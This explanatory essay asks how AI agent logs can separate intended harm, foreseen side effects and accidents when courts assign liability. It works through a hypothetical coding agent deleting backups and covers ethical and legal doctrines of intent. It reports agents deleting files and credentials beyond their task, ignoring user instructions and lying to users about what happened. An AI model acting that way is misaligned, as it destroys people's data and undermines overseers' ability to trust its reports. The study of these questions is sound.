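# Telling intended actions from side effects in AI agent logs, for liability purposes

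## What does an AI agent's log contain, and what is it being asked to show?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by operating other software, such as a command shell, a browser or a payment service. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, finds the commands in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next step. One session can include hundreds of these rounds, often with nobody watching.

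In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files they could reach, including wiped drives, erased home directories and leaked credentials. After such an incident, the company that ran the agent usually has a log, the stored record of the run. Lawyers and investigators search it to find out whether the harm was deliberate, knowingly accepted or a mistake, which courts have long asked about harm caused by people.

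*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defends asking whether a machine intended an outcome. Courts attach different consequences to premeditated acts and unintended mistakes, and much of the theory of intention applies to any planner that pursues goals with limited resources, whether or not it is conscious. Here, words such as "aim", "know" and "believe" describe what steers the agent's actions and don't imply inner experience.

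### One run, step by step

Suppose a company's software build fails because a disk is full. An engineer tells a coding agent to free enough space for the build to pass. The agent lists the folders by size, deletes a large one and reruns the build, which passes. The next morning the company discovers that its backups are lost.

The log of this run opens with the engineer's request and any standing orders that the deployer (the firm that put the agent into service) wrote for every session. This instruction layer records that someone sent these words at this time.

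Reasoning text comes next, perhaps a few lines about which folder looks safe to remove. The model generated this text, and whether it reports what drove the action is a separate question, which other experiments have studied. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, describes a reasoning trace as model output rather than an observation of the computation behind that output. The survey distinguishes links that the running software recorded, links that an analyst inferred afterwards, and links that rest on the agent's own account, and it calls the last kind the weakest.

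The log often lacks the model's original reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, customers can retrieve only a summary written by a different model, and newer models return an empty reasoning field unless the customer requests that summary. OpenAI's API doesn't return raw reasoning either, and customers can store it only in opaque or encrypted form. The company in the example may therefore have only a paraphrase of the model's reasoning, or nothing.

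The tool call comes next. In this example it is the shell command `rm -rf /data/old`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The model wrote the command and the harness ran it. Because the log records the command itself, readers don't have to rely on the model's account of it.

Before running a command, the harness may ask a person to approve it. In the log format that Anthropic documents, one field records "accept" or "reject" and another records where the decision came from, which may be a user, a configuration setting or a script. If a person did click, the entry shows that they clicked but very little about what they understood. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The company suspects that users approve out of habit, though it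 adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The prompts are also uninformative because they display the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet whoever approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The result is whatever the software returned, so it also records an event. In the example it is nearly blank, because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent then tells the engineer that it cleared some old files and that the build now passes. This closing message is again generated text.

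The last item is the change to the outside system, such as which files were actually deleted. This matters most for liability, and many logs do not contain it. A command string is a poor guide to effects, because several commands can do the same thing and what each one does can depend on its arguments and surroundings. Researchers who need to know the effects therefore keep a second record. For *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do more than they were asked on harmless tasks, Qu, Zhang and colleagues took snapshots of the file system before and after each run. They also captured shell commands separately from the agent's built-in file edits, which never pass through the shell.

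Logs in everyday use are less complete than this sequence suggests. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep reasoning or the permissions in force. Default settings leave out more. Claude Code can link each prompt to the tool executions it triggers, but this tracing is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*. The logs that customers export from Cowork, another of the company's agents, also omit prompt text, responses and tool inputs by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

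Different parties also hold different parts of the record. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's vendor sees the calls to the model, the operator runs the tools, and the victim sees only the effects. Someone has to combine information from all three to get anything close to a full log.

### One command, three cases

Intended harm is harm that is either the agent's aim or a means to it, and both count equally. If a saboteur set an agent to destroy the backups, the loss of the backups would be the agent's aim. On harm as a means, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), in its account of responsibility for AI, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. A foreseen side effect is harm that the agent expected but that did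 nothing to further its aim. An accident is harm that the agent neither aimed at nor expected, even if it was careless not to expect it.

The disk-space run fits all three definitions, depending on facts that the story has so far left open.

- Case A: the folder holds the backups, and the agent deletes them because they take up the space.
- Case B: the space comes from temporary files. The agent knows that the folder also holds a small index without which the backups, stored elsewhere, are unreadable. It deletes the folder anyway.
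- Case C: the agent believes that the folder holds only temporary files.

One way to tell case A from case B is to imagine that the harm had not occurred. If the backups in case A had stayed on the disk, the agent would have freed no space and its plan would have failed. If the index in case B had survived, the build would still have passed, because losing the index contributed nothing to that result. Case C looks like case B on this test, but the agent foresaw the loss in B and not in C.

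The tool call does not distinguish between these cases. In each one, the log contains the same command, the same blank result and a successful build, and the backups are gone. If a snapshot of the disk from just before the deletion showed a folder full of backups, it would rule out case B as described. If it showed a folder of temporary files with an index in it, it would rule out case A. Neither finding would rule out case C, which depends on what the agent believed, because an agent can be wrong about what either folder contains.

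Something similar happened in a test by Qu and colleagues, who gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy up a directory of five files. Two were obvious rubbish, and one, named `.env.old`, was the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it. The benchmark counts an action as overeager if it changes something and falls outside what the user authorised. That rule is sensible for measuring how often agents overstep, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that mistook the credentials for rubbish from one that recognised them and deleted them anyway.

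### Clues beyond the command

Other entries in the log may do better. If the log is complete and the agent's text candid, the three cases might leave traces like these:

| Clue | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | names the backups as the thing to remove | names the temporary files, mentions the index, goes ahead | mentions temporary files only |
| Files read beforehand | a listing that shows large backup files | a note explaining what the index does | the folder's name and size, nothing inside it |
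| Warnings received | an instruction to leave backups alone | a notice that the backups depend on the index | none, or one about another folder |
| Behaviour afterwards | reports that it removed old backups | reports the freed space, perhaps offers to rebuild the index | carries on until a restore fails |

Reasoning text is the most direct clue to what an agent intended. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate deliberate harmful steps from slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent means to save a file, but calls it an imperfect proxy.

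Files read and warnings received are useful evidence because they are events. If the log shows that the agent opened a note about the index two minutes before it deleted the folder, case C becomes hard to maintain. But when a session grows long, the harness compresses its history, and earlier material can drop out of what the model receives. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which a user's instruction had disappeared in this way, and another 38 in which the agent simply ignored one. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the model's input at the moment of the command, because a warning earlier in the log may no longer have been in it. Even a warning that was still in the input shows only that the information was available. To learn whether it made any difference, the investigator would have to run the agent again without it.

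The agent's behaviour afterwards is the weakest of the four. Among the reports in which the agent's reaction is known, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied about what had happened in 11%. People chose to post these incidents publicly, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general. Carrying on fits case C, but it fits case A just as well if the agent treated old backups as expendable. An apology that comes only after the user complains may be a response to the complaint. Calling a false report a lie presupposes what the agent knew, which is what the investigator hoped to learn from the report.

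### The agent and the people behind it

All of this concerns what the agent was doing. What the people behind it intended, or should have foreseen, is a separate question. Those people include the developer who built the agent, the deployer, and the user who gave it the task. The two answers can differ in either direction. The engineer in the example wanted a working build and meant no harm in both case A and case C. But if a resentful employee who knows what the folder holds tells the agent that it contains only temporary files and can be deleted, the agent is in case C, while the employee has destroyed the backups on purpose.

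The literature uses nearly the same words for both questions, which can cause confusion. Chocron and colleagues call harm "unintentional" when the operator is benign, so cases A, B and C are all unintentional by their definition. Jones and colleagues call behaviour "unintended" when it departs from what the user wanted, but they also require the agent to have deliberately worked towards the harmful outcome. They would therefore call case A unintended, although this report calls it intended.

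The evidence for the human side is also different. An investigator looks at the instruction, permissions and approval settings, then outside the log at test results, earlier complaints and internal memos. Small choices by people can matter a good deal. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of the permitted scope from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0% to 17.1%. A deployer who knew of that result and still gave agents vague instructions bears some responsibility, whatever the agent believed about the folder.

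*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a test that would let courts decide many civil claims without examining the agent itself. The timestamped log would be the main evidence, and courts would check it for only four things: whether a human set an objective, whether a chain of steps connects that objective to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk line without confirmation. If the permissions and approvals are the same in cases A, B and C, all four checks give the same results in each case. If Yao is right, a court could then assign the loss without deciding which of the three had occurred.

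Other parties also have reasons to want a loss classified as intended or as a side effect. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, notes that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and predicts claims against companies that only use agents as well as those that build them. A claimant would like to show that somebody saw the loss coming. A deployer would like to show that the agent departed from its orders, which shifts attention to the developer. An insurer has to decide whether the loss counts as an accident under the policy. An auditor has to decide what to repair before the agent runs again, and the repair depends on the case, since the agent in case C needed better information about the folder, while the agents in A and B had that information and deleted the folder anyway.

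## How do ethics and law separate intended harm, foreseen harm and accident?

Philosophers and lawyers both sort harms into intended, foreseen and accidental, but they draw the main line in different places. The philosophical tradition of double effect separates harm that is part of the plan from harm that only follows from it. Much of the law groups intended harm with harm the actor was sure would happen, and separates both from harm the actor merely risked. Anyone reading the log of the disk-space run needs to know which distinction matters for the claim. The comparison below treats the agent as if it were a person, since whether an AI's state of mind counts in law is a separate question.

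### The doctrine of double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about self-defence. Augustine had held that private people may not kill even to save themselves, because doing so shows too much self-love. Aquinas replied that an act can have two effects, only one of them intended. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, not to kill the attacker. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than the defence needs acts unlawfully. On one reading, he was forbidding people to make killing their goal, because a defender who aims to kill will fight more viciously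 than one who aims to survive.

Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets all four of these:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The actor intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

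The doctrine of double effect is usually illustrated with two wartime bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill people who live nearby. Suppose that both raids kill the same number of people and that both pilots were equally certain of the deaths. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly because his plan depends on the deaths, while the tactical bomber may go ahead if the factory is important enough.

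The test that separated case A from case B also applies here. The test is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not happen. If every civilian had survived, the tactical bomber would still have destroyed the factory, but the terror bomber would have achieved nothing. Computer scientists have since written mathematical versions of this test. It applies to the plan as the actor understood it, so a terror bomber intends the deaths even if they stiffen the enemy's resolve. Similarly, an agent that deletes backups to make room for a build has used the deletion as a means, even if the build was failing for a reason other than lack of space.

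The doctrine of double effect permits a foreseen harm only if it is proportionate to the good, though people often misread the doctrine as a general excuse for side effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor who gave a kidney-stone patient a fatal dose of morphine for the pain could not defend himself by saying that he only foresaw the death. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an actor who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that actors must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. The customary rules of war also require forces to warn civilians when circumstances permit, a duty missing from the standard example of the tactical bomber.

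Case B fails on these grounds, although the loss was only a side effect. A passing build does not justify losing a company's backups, and the agent could have avoided the loss and still got the build to pass by first copying one small file elsewhere or by asking the engineer. A deployer who shows that the agent did not aim at a loss has therefore met only part of the doctrine's requirements. The deployer would also have to show from the log that the agent had a good enough reason and no less harmful way of doing the job.

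### How finely to describe the harm

The test for a means depends on how the harm is described, and people can dispute the description. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett raised it using the case of the terror bomber. He observed that, strictly, the bomber only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they lay lifeless until then and afterwards revived. By that reasoning, he intends their deaths no more than the tactical bomber does, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

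The traditional medical examples of the doctrine of double effect have the same problem. Its Catholic defenders would let a surgeon remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but not perform an abortion to save her life. Critics find it hard to see why the death of the fetus is a side effect of the first operation but a means in the second.

A defence lawyer could make the same argument in case A. The agent needed the disk space the backups took up, but it did not need the company to be without backups. The build would still have passed if a second copy had existed in another building. The harm was a means if it is described as "removing these files from this disk", but a side effect if it is described as "leaving the company unable to restore its data", which makes case A resemble case B.

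One reply is that some things are too close together to intend separately. Someone who deletes what he knows is the only copy of a file can hardly claim that he didn't intend to lose it. This is intuitively right, but it needs a rule for how close the two things must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution has emerged.

In 1989, Warren Quinn dropped the requirement that the actor intend the harm itself. He asked instead whether the actor deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose precisely because they are involved, and whether they are harmed through it. The terror bomber involves the civilians in this way whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead, while the tactical bomber has no use for them. Quinn wrote about people, but if his idea extends to property, it distinguishes the two disk-space cases well: the agent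 in case A got its space by removing the backups in particular, whereas the index in case B served none of the agent's purposes.

Quinn's version applies broadly. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades uses his own body as a means, so the doctrine can no longer excuse him on the ground that his death was a side effect. Quinn could accept some results like this because he held that harm of the terror bomber's kind needs a stronger justification, not that it is absolutely forbidden.

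Closeness also affects how much an agent's stated goal can prove. A line of reasoning text such as "my only goal is to free space" gives the agent's end but not its means. Similarly, a man who kills someone he suspects of plotting against him can say that he intended only his own safety. That may be true of his motive, but the killing was still his means. Investigators would do well to settle on a description of the harm, such as "the loss of the last copy of certain files", before they ask whether the agent intended it.

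### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Some philosophers accept that intending differs from foreseeing but deny that the difference determines whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very odd to tell him the answer depends on what he would be intending when he released the bombs. She thought the answer should concern the factory, the hospital and whether the war is just. In 2008, T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, although it can explain what was wrong with the person's reasoning.

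Defenders of double effect can answer that intentions shape what people go on to do. Michael Bratman, who made the two bombers a standard example in the study of planning, pointed out that a terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians and keep track of whether he will succeed. If he hears that they are about to leave the city, he may bring the raid forward. The same news is no obstacle to the tactical bomber. A rule against intending harm could then be a rule against carrying out plans that involve adjusting one's actions to bring the harm about. Scanlon can grant most of this, since he accepts that intentions help to predict what a person will do next. He can still hold that each further act is right or wrong because of its effects and the reasons for and against it.

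Liability depends less on this dispute than ethics does. Even if Scanlon is right, intention still bears on how well or badly the actor deliberated, and criminal courts grade offenders on something close to that. Investigators can use Bratman's observation whichever side is right. If the first deletion had failed with a permissions error, the agent in case A would have looked for another way to remove the backups. The agent in case B would have looked for another way to remove the temporary files, and if that method spared the index, it would have had no reason to go back and delete it. Investigators can therefore distinguish the two cases using a log that contains failed attempts and changes of plan, but not from a single successful command.

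### The four grades of the Model Penal Code

Lawyers use the Latin term *mens rea*, "guilty mind", for the state of mind that an offence requires. In the United States the most influential definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that it was directed mainly at legislatures, which it urged to give up words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" because these had no fixed meaning. The Code replaces them with four grades. For a harm that results from someone's conduct, they run from most to least blameworthy as follows:

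- **Purpose:** it is the person's conscious object to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act.
- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

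Purpose and knowledge roughly match intended harm and foreseen side effects, but people can foresee a result without the practical certainty that knowledge requires. If the agent in case B had thought there was, say, a 70% chance that the backups depended on the index, it would have foreseen the loss, but under the Code it would have been reckless rather than knowing. Some accidents are reckless too. An agent may think a folder is probably rubbish, notice a real chance that it holds something vital, and delete it without looking. It consciously ran the risk even though it did not expect the harm. The agent's confidence therefore matters as well as what it believed, and reasoning text that mentions a danger may not show how likely the agent thought the harm was.

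The *Model Penal Code* sets a lower threshold for knowing existing facts than for knowing results. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. This makes it harder to avoid liability by deliberately not checking. In the disk-space run, the presence of the index in the folder is an existing fact, so awareness of a high probability would be enough, but the ruin of the backups is a result, so knowledge would require practical certainty. A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so a person in case C's position could not be guilty of an offence that requires purpose or knowledge.

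The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters more for some offences than for others. A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and recklessness is enough where the law does not specify a grade. For these offences, cases A and B have the same outcome and the closeness problem does not arise, because jurors don't have to decide whether the loss was a means if the actor was practically certain of it.

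In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely" and does not include knowledge. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" for its highest grade of culpability, with the same test of conscious object. English judges give the word a wider meaning.

### Direct and oblique intent in English law

In English law, a person directly intends a result that is his aim. He may also intend a result that he did not aim at but knew to be virtually certain, which is called oblique intent. In *Moloney*, a 1985 murder appeal, Lord Bridge said that a man who boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester intends to go there, even if he only wants to get away from somebody and Manchester is the last place he would choose.

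The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). In a fit of anger, a father threw his baby son, who was three months old, against something hard, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm, and the prosecution accepted that the father had wanted neither. The jury had to decide whether what he foresaw was enough to count as intention.

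The trial judge first told the jurors that they could infer intention only if serious harm was a virtual certainty and the father had appreciated that. The next day he told them it would be enough if the father must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jurors convicted the father of murder. The House of Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter, because the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

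The House of Lords approved wording from *Nedrick*, a 1986 case in which a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. Where the defendant may not have wanted the harm, jurors may find that he intended it only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he appreciated this.

English judges tried several lower thresholds before reaching this one. In *Smith* (1961), a driver killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, and the Lords treated the driver as having intended whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burnt down a rival's house and killed the children inside. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction but disagreed on whether she had to foresee death or serious harm as highly probable,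 probable or a serious risk.

Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment in *Woollin*, conceded that a terrorist might escape a murder conviction under the stricter test if his bomb killed a member of the disposal team, since he may not have thought that death virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought a manslaughter conviction would be adequate in such a case, because it can also carry a life sentence.

Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", but the direction only limits when jurors may find intention and never requires them to find it. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal preferred to treat the direction as a rule of evidence, though it thought the difference between the two views very small at this level of certainty. According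 to a summary of a later appeal by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA, 2004), the direction can help the prosecution when the defendant had no purpose to kill or seriously injure. If a person had done what the agent did in case B, jurors might be sure that he knew the backups would be lost and still have some freedom not to call the loss intended.

Parliament may yet change these definitions. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms of English law, is reviewing homicide law, including how it defines mental elements (Law Commission, *Homicide law*, 2025). Its consultation paper proposes to reserve first-degree murder for people who intended to kill (summarised in Law Commission, *Homicide Offences*, 2026). Reckless manslaughter would cover people who were aware of a risk of death or serious injury and took it when doing so was unreasonable in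 the circumstances as they knew or believed them to be. The final report is due in 2028 (Law Commission, *Law of homicide*, 2026).

### Substantial certainty in American tort law

A company that loses its backups is more likely to sue than to see anyone prosecuted. Tort law, which governs civil claims for wrongs such as battery and negligence, has its own definition of intent. Under the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law that American courts often follow, a person intends a consequence if he either acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to result.

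The standard example is *Garratt v. Dailey*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1955. A five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The court held that he could be liable for battery even if he had not meant to hurt or trick her, provided he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. It sent the case back to the trial judge to determine what the boy knew.

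The most recent Restatement limits this idea to knowledge about a particular victim, or about someone in a small group in one place. Otherwise a firm that puts up tall buildings would intend its workers' injuries, because it knows from past figures that some workers will be hurt. Similarly, a developer that releases a coding agent to a million customers may be quite sure that some of them will lose files, but under this limit it does not intend any of those losses. The same knowledge could still support a negligence claim.

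### Where ethics and law part

If a person had done what the agent did in each of the three cases, the schemes would classify the loss of the backups roughly like this:

| Case | Double effect | Model Penal Code | English criminal law | American tort law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletes the backups for their space | Harm used as a means | Purpose | Direct intent | Intent, through purpose |
| B: deletes the folder, knowing that the backups depend on the index | Side effect, excused only if proportionate and hard to avoid | Knowledge | Oblique intent, if the jury finds it | Intent, through substantial certainty |
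| C: believes that the folder holds only temporary files | Outside the doctrine, since the actor did not foresee the harm | Negligence, if the mistake was gross | No intent, possibly negligence | Negligence, if a careful person would have checked |

The row for case A assumes that deleting the backups and losing them are too close to separate. If a court did separate them, case A would move to the second row. That could matter under the Code for an offence that requires purpose, but it would change nothing in tort law, because the actor was certain of the loss anyway.

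Case B shows the split between ethics and law most clearly. A philosopher who accepts double effect and an English judge could agree on every fact and still classify the harm differently. According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber does not intend the civilian deaths, but he is virtually certain of them, and under *Woollin* that is enough for jurors to find intent. Judges who want to protect people who cause foreseen harm for good reasons therefore have to rely on a reason other than lack of intent.

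Doctors are the usual example. At the trial of John Bodkin Adams in 1957, Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that a doctor may do what is proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if it incidentally shortens life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that US Chief Justice Rehnquist invoked double effect in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) to defend both the sedation of dying patients and pain relief that might hasten death. Specialists in palliative care say that opioids very rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly, so the example rests on a mistake about the drugs. The definition of recklessness also allows for good reasons, because it covers only unjustifiable risks. A surgeon who takes a substantial risk by operating on a patient who would otherwise die is not reckless.

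Tort law treats a harm that the actor knew was coming as intended. For most claims over an agent's actions, this weakens the argument that a loss was "only a side effect", though the argument still helps against an accusation that requires purpose. The deployer would do better to show that the agent did not know the harm was coming. Investigators may therefore want to spend less effort on separating case A from case B and more on separating case B from case C, which depends on what the agent had read and how it interpreted it.

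### How courts infer a state of mind

Nobody can observe another person's intention, so courts infer it from conduct and circumstances. Under section 8 of England's Criminal Justice Act 1967, jurors don't have to conclude that a defendant intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. They must consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper.

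Jurors usually start with probability. The trial judge in *Woollin* suggested that they write down two questions: how probable serious injury was from the father's throw, and whether he foresaw it at that moment or just before. In the earlier case of *Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge and killed a taxi driver. They said that they had only meant to block the road. Lord Scarman reasoned that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the person foresaw it, and that if he foresaw it, he is more likely to have intended it.

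More specific evidence can then strengthen or weaken the inference. It includes what the person had been told, how he prepared, whether he tried to avoid the harm and what he did afterwards. In *Matthews and Alleyne* the defendants threw a young man from a bridge into a river, where he drowned. There was evidence that he had said he could not swim, which bore directly on what they knew. An agent's log can provide similar evidence, such as the files the agent opened and the warnings it received.

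The inference from probability to foresight transfers less well to AI agents. Jurors can safely assume that any adult knows what happens to a baby thrown on to a hard surface, but they can't assume that an agent knows the likely results of its actions. A model may have detailed knowledge of an obscure backup format and still miss something that a junior administrator would guess from the folder's name. The harness may also have dropped an earlier warning when it compressed the session. So if a deletion was almost certain to ruin the backups, that is weaker evidence of foresight in an agent than in an experienced engineer.

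In *Woollin*, the Court of Appeal had said that judges need to use the phrase "virtual certainty" only when the sole evidence of intent is what the defendant did and what came of it. The House of Lords rejected this. Lord Steyn pointed out that jurors might disbelieve the other evidence, and a judge would then need different tests depending on what the jurors accepted. By the same logic, the standard for intent should not drop when an agent's reasoning text is missing from the logs or distrusted, even though the standard is then harder to meet.

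### What people call intentional

Jurors also bring their own sense of the word "intentional" to court, and it does not follow any of these schemes. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, showed this with a short story given to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. About half the participants read a nearly identical version in which "help" replaced "harm".

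Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people, in which a lieutenant sends a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he did so intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Those who assigned more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

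These were small samples from one city, but the result has held up. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of explanations for it, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry in the chairman story.

Researchers disagree more about what the effect means. Some think moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman and have no better word. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect is an artefact of the experiments and reflects how people use the concept in hypothetical cases. If he is right, jurors in a real trial might be less prone to it, though they too would hear a story about strangers and answer a question someone else had framed.

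The 82% may have been right. The chairman knew that the harm was coming, so an English jury could call it intended, though under the Model Penal Code he acted knowingly and not "intentionally". The gap between the responses to the two versions is harder to explain, because the chairman's foresight and indifference are identical in both, and every legal test described above depends on what the actor aimed at or foresaw. If disapproval changes what people call a side effect, they may be making the moral judgment first and then choosing a description to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for double effect, which requires separating intended harm from side effects before making the moral judgment.

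An agent's reasoning text could easily provoke the same reaction. Suppose an agent writes "the index isn't relevant to the build, deleting the folder". An engineer may read this as a routine note about scope, but to jurors who have just heard that a company lost ten years of records, it may sound very much like the chairman. They would probably react differently to the same words if the deletion had happened to remove malware. A judge or expert could reduce this risk by asking first what the agent expected to happen, then whether its plan needed that result, and using the word "intentional" only after both questions are answered.

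## Whose intent matters when an AI agent causes harm?

In law, an AI agent is property and not a person, so nobody can sue it, prosecute it or collect damages from it. Laws about animals work in a similar way. *Law-Following AI* points out that they protect animals by imposing duties on humans. If the backups lost in the disk-space run belonged to a client, the client could sue the company that deployed the agent, the developer that built it and perhaps the engineer who gave it the task.

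The agent's aims or knowledge can still affect the claim, either as evidence about one of these people or through a legal rule that attributes them to that person. If the log shows that the engineer asked only for disk space and the agent chose the backups itself, that is evidence that the engineer did not plan the loss. Courts already attribute employees' knowledge to companies. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, cited in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. If courts included an agent's knowledge in that total, the company in case B would count as having known that deleting the folder would ruin the backups, even though no human there knew it.

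### Attribution through agency law

Agency law looks like the natural source for such a rule, because it holds a principal (the person who delegates a task) responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. Under *respondeat superior*, for example, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job.

Mukherjee and Chang object that legal agency requires two persons who both consent to it, and an agent who owes the principal a duty of loyalty, whereas software can't consent or owe duties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that an AI system is not a person but argue that courts can still borrow the rules of agency. They point to American statutes on electronic commerce, which recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the deal. The decision to deploy the software supplies the intent. In their view, a company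 that gives an agent a broad task takes on more risk, just as an employer does by giving an employee more discretion.

These statutes are a weak precedent for a claim over lost backups, because contract law judges parties by their outward conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said afterwards that it was a joke, but the court enforced the agreement. A court can likewise enforce a software-made contract without deciding what the software believed. If a claim or criminal charge depends on intent or knowledge, the court has to decide what the software intended or knew, or find a rule that replaces that question.

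### Objective standards for the people involved

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would mostly replace the test of intent with one of reasonable care. They start from the premise that AI programs, at least those of 2024, don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intent, companies might escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a worker with software. Liability should therefore depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care, even where a human actor's liability would depend on whether they acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose.

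Under this approach, the client's lawyer would ask whether a careful company would let an agent delete folders without a backup or an approval step. The answer is the same in cases A, B and C. The log would still be useful, mainly as a record of permissions, warnings and approvals.

Ayres and Balkin still leave some role for machine intent. Where a legal rule requires intention, they would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Deleting a folder without looking inside it can foreseeably destroy something valuable, so the loss in case C could count as intended under this presumption. English judges once applied a similar rule to people in *Smith*, but Parliament later abolished it.

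They argue that software should be treated differently because subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove what the speaker understood, partly because people who fear prosecution may censor themselves. An AI program has no liberty to protect, but the legal consequences of the presumption would fall on a person or a company, and some of them are meant for people who chose to do harm. The presumption is therefore easier to defend when it leads to compensation than when it leads to punishment.

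The precedent they offer is also narrower than their proposal. They write that the law presumes that people who injure others intended the consequences, but the Restatement comment they cite covers an actor who *knows* that the consequences are certain or substantially certain, which is true in case B but not in case C.

### Treating conduct as intentional for one purpose at a time

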